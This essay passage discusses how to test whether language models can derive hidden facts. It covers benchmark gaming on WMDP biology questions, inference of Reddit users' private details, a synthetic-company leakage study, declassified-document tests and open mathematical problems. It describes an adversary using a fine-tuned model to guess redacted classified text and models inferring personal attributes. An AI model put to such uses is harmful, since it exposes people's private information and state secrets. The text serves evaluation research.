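The multiple-choice questions, from the WMDP set that Apertus's developers also used, were easy to game. Always choosing the longest of the four options gave a score of 46 per cent on the biology questions, compared with 25 per cent expected from random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also added documents with deliberately false biology to the training text, hoping to make the models more ignorant. Further training on these documents often raised the scores instead, perhaps because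 the models became familiar enough with the style of the subject to guess better. A tester who saw only the higher score might have mistaken better guessing for greater knowledge of biology.

The filtered models did well when the researchers put the relevant text in the prompt. For this test, the researchers took the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers and generated a question from each that a non-expert would struggle to answer alone but could easily answer with the abstract. The result shows an important gap in the protection, because a model that can search the web can find such passages itself.

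It does not show derivation, however, since each abstract contained the answer. The other problem is that the filter took out documents on the whole subject, and so removed the clues along with the facts. At Marrow Creek, this would be like removing the leaflet, the works calendar and the canvas merchant's accounts because they all mention tents. A model that then failed to give the yearly output would have had no clues from which to derive it.

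To test derivation, the researchers would have to remove the documents that state the answer and leave the rest. They could then train a second model without one of the clues, as the Army's analysts could do with TRACLM. Filtering would need little computing, since it took less than 1 per cent as much as training did. But O'Brien and colleagues did not try to build competitive models, and they stopped training when the unfiltered one reached 50 per cent on the biology questions. A model of that size might fail to connect two facts that a leading model would connect immediately, and only a large developer can afford to repeat the experiment with a model as large as the leading one.

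### Private facts and public traces

Personal details can also serve as the hidden facts. In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), Robin Staab and colleagues gave language models the comments of real Reddit users and asked where each user lived, how much they earned and other such questions. The best model's first guess was right about 85 per cent of the time. The researchers did not know the truth about these users, so they checked the guesses against labels made by people who had read the profiles. The test therefore measured only how well a model could infer what a careful human reader could infer from the comments.

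*Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026), by the independent researcher Al Ameen, uses 16 invented companies, each with a complete set of private facts and a public record covering 18 months. Al Ameen wrote 128 questions that a competitor might ask, such as whether an acquisition was pending, and scored the answers against the private facts. His answer key covered 1,842 of the 2,048 combinations of company and question.

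He found that the resulting score mixes three things together. He separates them with the formula

accuracy = *L* × *R* + *G*,

where *L* is the share of questions whose answers the public record supports, *R* is the share of those that the reader gets right, and *G* is the share of all questions that the reader gets right by luck, without support. Suppose the public record supports 20 of 100 questions about Marrow Creek. A model that answers 15 of the 20 correctly and guesses 25 of the others scores 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.25, or 40 per cent. A better model that answers all 20 and admits that it doesn't know the rest scores only 20 per cent.

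Al Ameen's results show how large the guessing term can be:

| Reader | Questions answered | Correct | Correct with an exact quotation | Quotation established the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 998 | 479 | – | – |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 508 | 212 | 156 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 345 | 185 | 98 | 3 |
| Gemma 4 | 307 | 148 | 90 | 27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98 | 55 | 54 | 35 |

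A rule that ignored the public record and always gave the most common answer got more right than any of the language models. Most companies, for example, are not about to be bought and do not publish notices saying so, which makes "no" a good guess that reveals nothing. The last two columns come from an audit of the quotations the models gave to support their correct answers. Most of Mistral's quotations were genuine but did not prove the answer. An examiner who treats a correct answer and a real document as proof that the model derived the answer from the document would often be wrong.

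For 56 of the 128 questions, none of the six readers, which included two versions of Al Ameen's own program, gave a correct answer for any company. The record may not have contained support for some of those answers, but the number fell from 61 when he added one more reader, so a still better reader might find more. He then added articles that stated the answers to 20 questions, which comprised 235 facts. The four language models found between 51 and 73 per cent of these facts. Because models can miss facts that an article states outright, a model's failure to derive an unstated fact does not show that the clues were missing.

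His own program, which uses no language model when it answers, found 80 per cent of the added facts in the same articles he had used to adjust it. He then froze the program and had another model write the facts up as interviews, podcasts and analysts' notes, and the program found only 16 per cent. Testers can inflate a model's score in the same way if they improve their prompts on the questions whose results they later report.

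Guessing works even better for people. For 16 invented individuals, guessing the most common answer among the other 15 was right in 798 of 1,515 cases, about 53 per cent. The companies and people were all synthetic, so these figures do not estimate how much real ones reveal. Al Ameen also counts a fact as supported whether the record states it or only implies it, so his formula does not separate recall from derivation. To separate them, a tester would have to split the supported questions into stated and implied ones and report *R* for each.

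### Secrets that officials have since released

When a government declassifies a document but hides some passages, it still has the original text, so guesses about those passages can be checked. In *AI and Declassification*, Adam Klein (2024), a former chairman of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, warns of a risk in this practice. Officials usually cover the passages that must stay secret with black boxes, but the surrounding text gives clues to what is hidden, and the size of a box can reveal the length of the hidden text, sometimes to the character. An adversary could fine-tune a model on leaked, stolen and published documents and have it suggest what the boxes hide, while an analyst discards the bad suggestions.

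Klein suspects the guesses might be quite good, but he describes no trial of them. He thinks an adversary would learn most from documents that officials released first with redactions and later with fewer or none. An expert he consulted called the truth revealed by comparing the versions "gold".

Testers could use the same pairs of documents. Suppose that in 2010 the army released a report from 1985 on the Marrow Creek works with the yearly output blacked out, and that it released the full report in May 2026. A model whose training text ended in December 2025 could not have read the figure there. A test on such documents would have four steps:

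1. Choose documents whose fuller versions appeared after the model's training text ended.
2. Write questions about the newly visible passages, and settle in advance which answers count as correct.
3. Put the questions to the model, with or without a collection of older public documents, and block its access to the web.
4. Score the replies against the fuller versions.

The testers would need no clearance and could publish everything. They should not ask the model about passages that are still redacted, because a correct guess would reveal classified information and they could not score the answers.

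Selecting an existing model costs less than training one, but only documents released in the last year or so are recent enough to test it. Training a model on older text gives far more choice. A model trained only on text from before 1990, for example, could be tested on everything that officials have released since. But there is much less digital text from that period, and the model would probably reason less well than a current one. An existing model would therefore give a better measure of current ability, while the model trained on older text would allow enough questions for precise figures.

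Either version needs several controls:

- Someone who knows the history of the subject should look for each answer in memoirs, newspapers and foreign archives from before the release. If the developer has published the training text, the testers should search that too.
- The end date of the training text may be wrong. A web page dated 2019 can contain a paragraph that its owner added in 2026, and developers may train a model further on newer material. The testers can ask about unrelated events from the months after the supposed end date. If the model knows about them, it has read later text.
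- Historians who have not seen the release should answer the same questions from the same older documents, to provide a human baseline.
- Each hidden question should have a partner whose answer was public all along. If the army hid the output for 1985 but had published the figure for 1975, the testers should ask for both. A model that fails on 1975 may know too little about the works for its failure on 1985 to mean anything.

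Random code names can also provide an unplanned check for leaks. If an official drew a project's code name at random from a list, nobody could derive it, so a model that gives the right name has almost certainly seen it somewhere. Suppose a model answers 16 of 40 hidden questions correctly and also gives two of ten random code names. If the other answers had leaked at the same rate, about eight of the 16 correct answers would come from leaks, and the model would have found the other eight among the 32 questions that had not leaked. Ten code names are too few for a firm correction, though, because the true leak rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 56 per cent.

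These controls cannot remove the bias introduced by the choice of documents. Officials are more willing to release facts that people already know or that no longer matter, and they keep the most sensitive passages redacted. Old secrets have also had decades to leave traces in histories and interviews. A model that did well on released documents would therefore probably do worse on current secrets of the same kind, but the test cannot show how much worse.

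Researchers already use declassified documents to test models on a related task. In *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification* (2025), a paper from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Gelbard and Hamilton had models predict whether a document had been unclassified, secret or top secret. Their best model correctly identified more than 70 per cent of the top secret documents. It was given the full text and had to supply only the label, so it did not have to work out anything that officials had hidden. The researchers also had to deal with documents that contained their own classification markings, from which a model could copy the answer.

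### Problems that nobody had solved

If testers give a model an open mathematical problem, the answer can't have leaked, because nobody had one. They also don't need an answer key, because any mathematician with the right training can check a proof line by line, and a computer program can check it if someone writes it in a formal language.

In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of 68 previously unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, in a run with a fixed budget. Even one correct proof is good evidence of reasoning here, because the model could not find a proof by ruling out wrong options, as it can on a multiple-choice test, and the examiners could not give away answers they didn't know. These results therefore satisfy most of the five premises much better than classified questions do. The 66 failures are weaker evidence about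 the model's reasoning, since human mathematicians had also failed to solve these problems.

The model may still have recalled a proof if somebody had solved the problem in an obscure paper and nobody noticed. Because the model solved only two of the 68 problems, one such paper in its training data could account for half its score. With only two proofs to check, the testers can compare both with the literature and show them to every specialist in the field, but an examiner with a classified answer can't ask the public whether anyone has seen it before.

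A model that can prove new theorems might still be poor at deriving secrets. A proof starts from the problem statement and published mathematics, and no missing document can make a correct proof wrong. Marrow Creek's output, however, depends on what people ordered, bought and sewed. A model estimating it from the canvas has to find the merchant's accounts, decide whether to trust them and guess the size of an army tent. Quist's objective secrets, such as the strength of an alloy, are closer to mathematics, but they too may depend on an unpublished measurement.

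A model that failed on all 68 problems could still reveal the army's figure, because finding a leaflet and a calendar and multiplying 200 by 300 takes no mathematical talent. Even a model that solved them all would get the figure wrong if the works had closed for repairs that August and nobody had mentioned it publicly.
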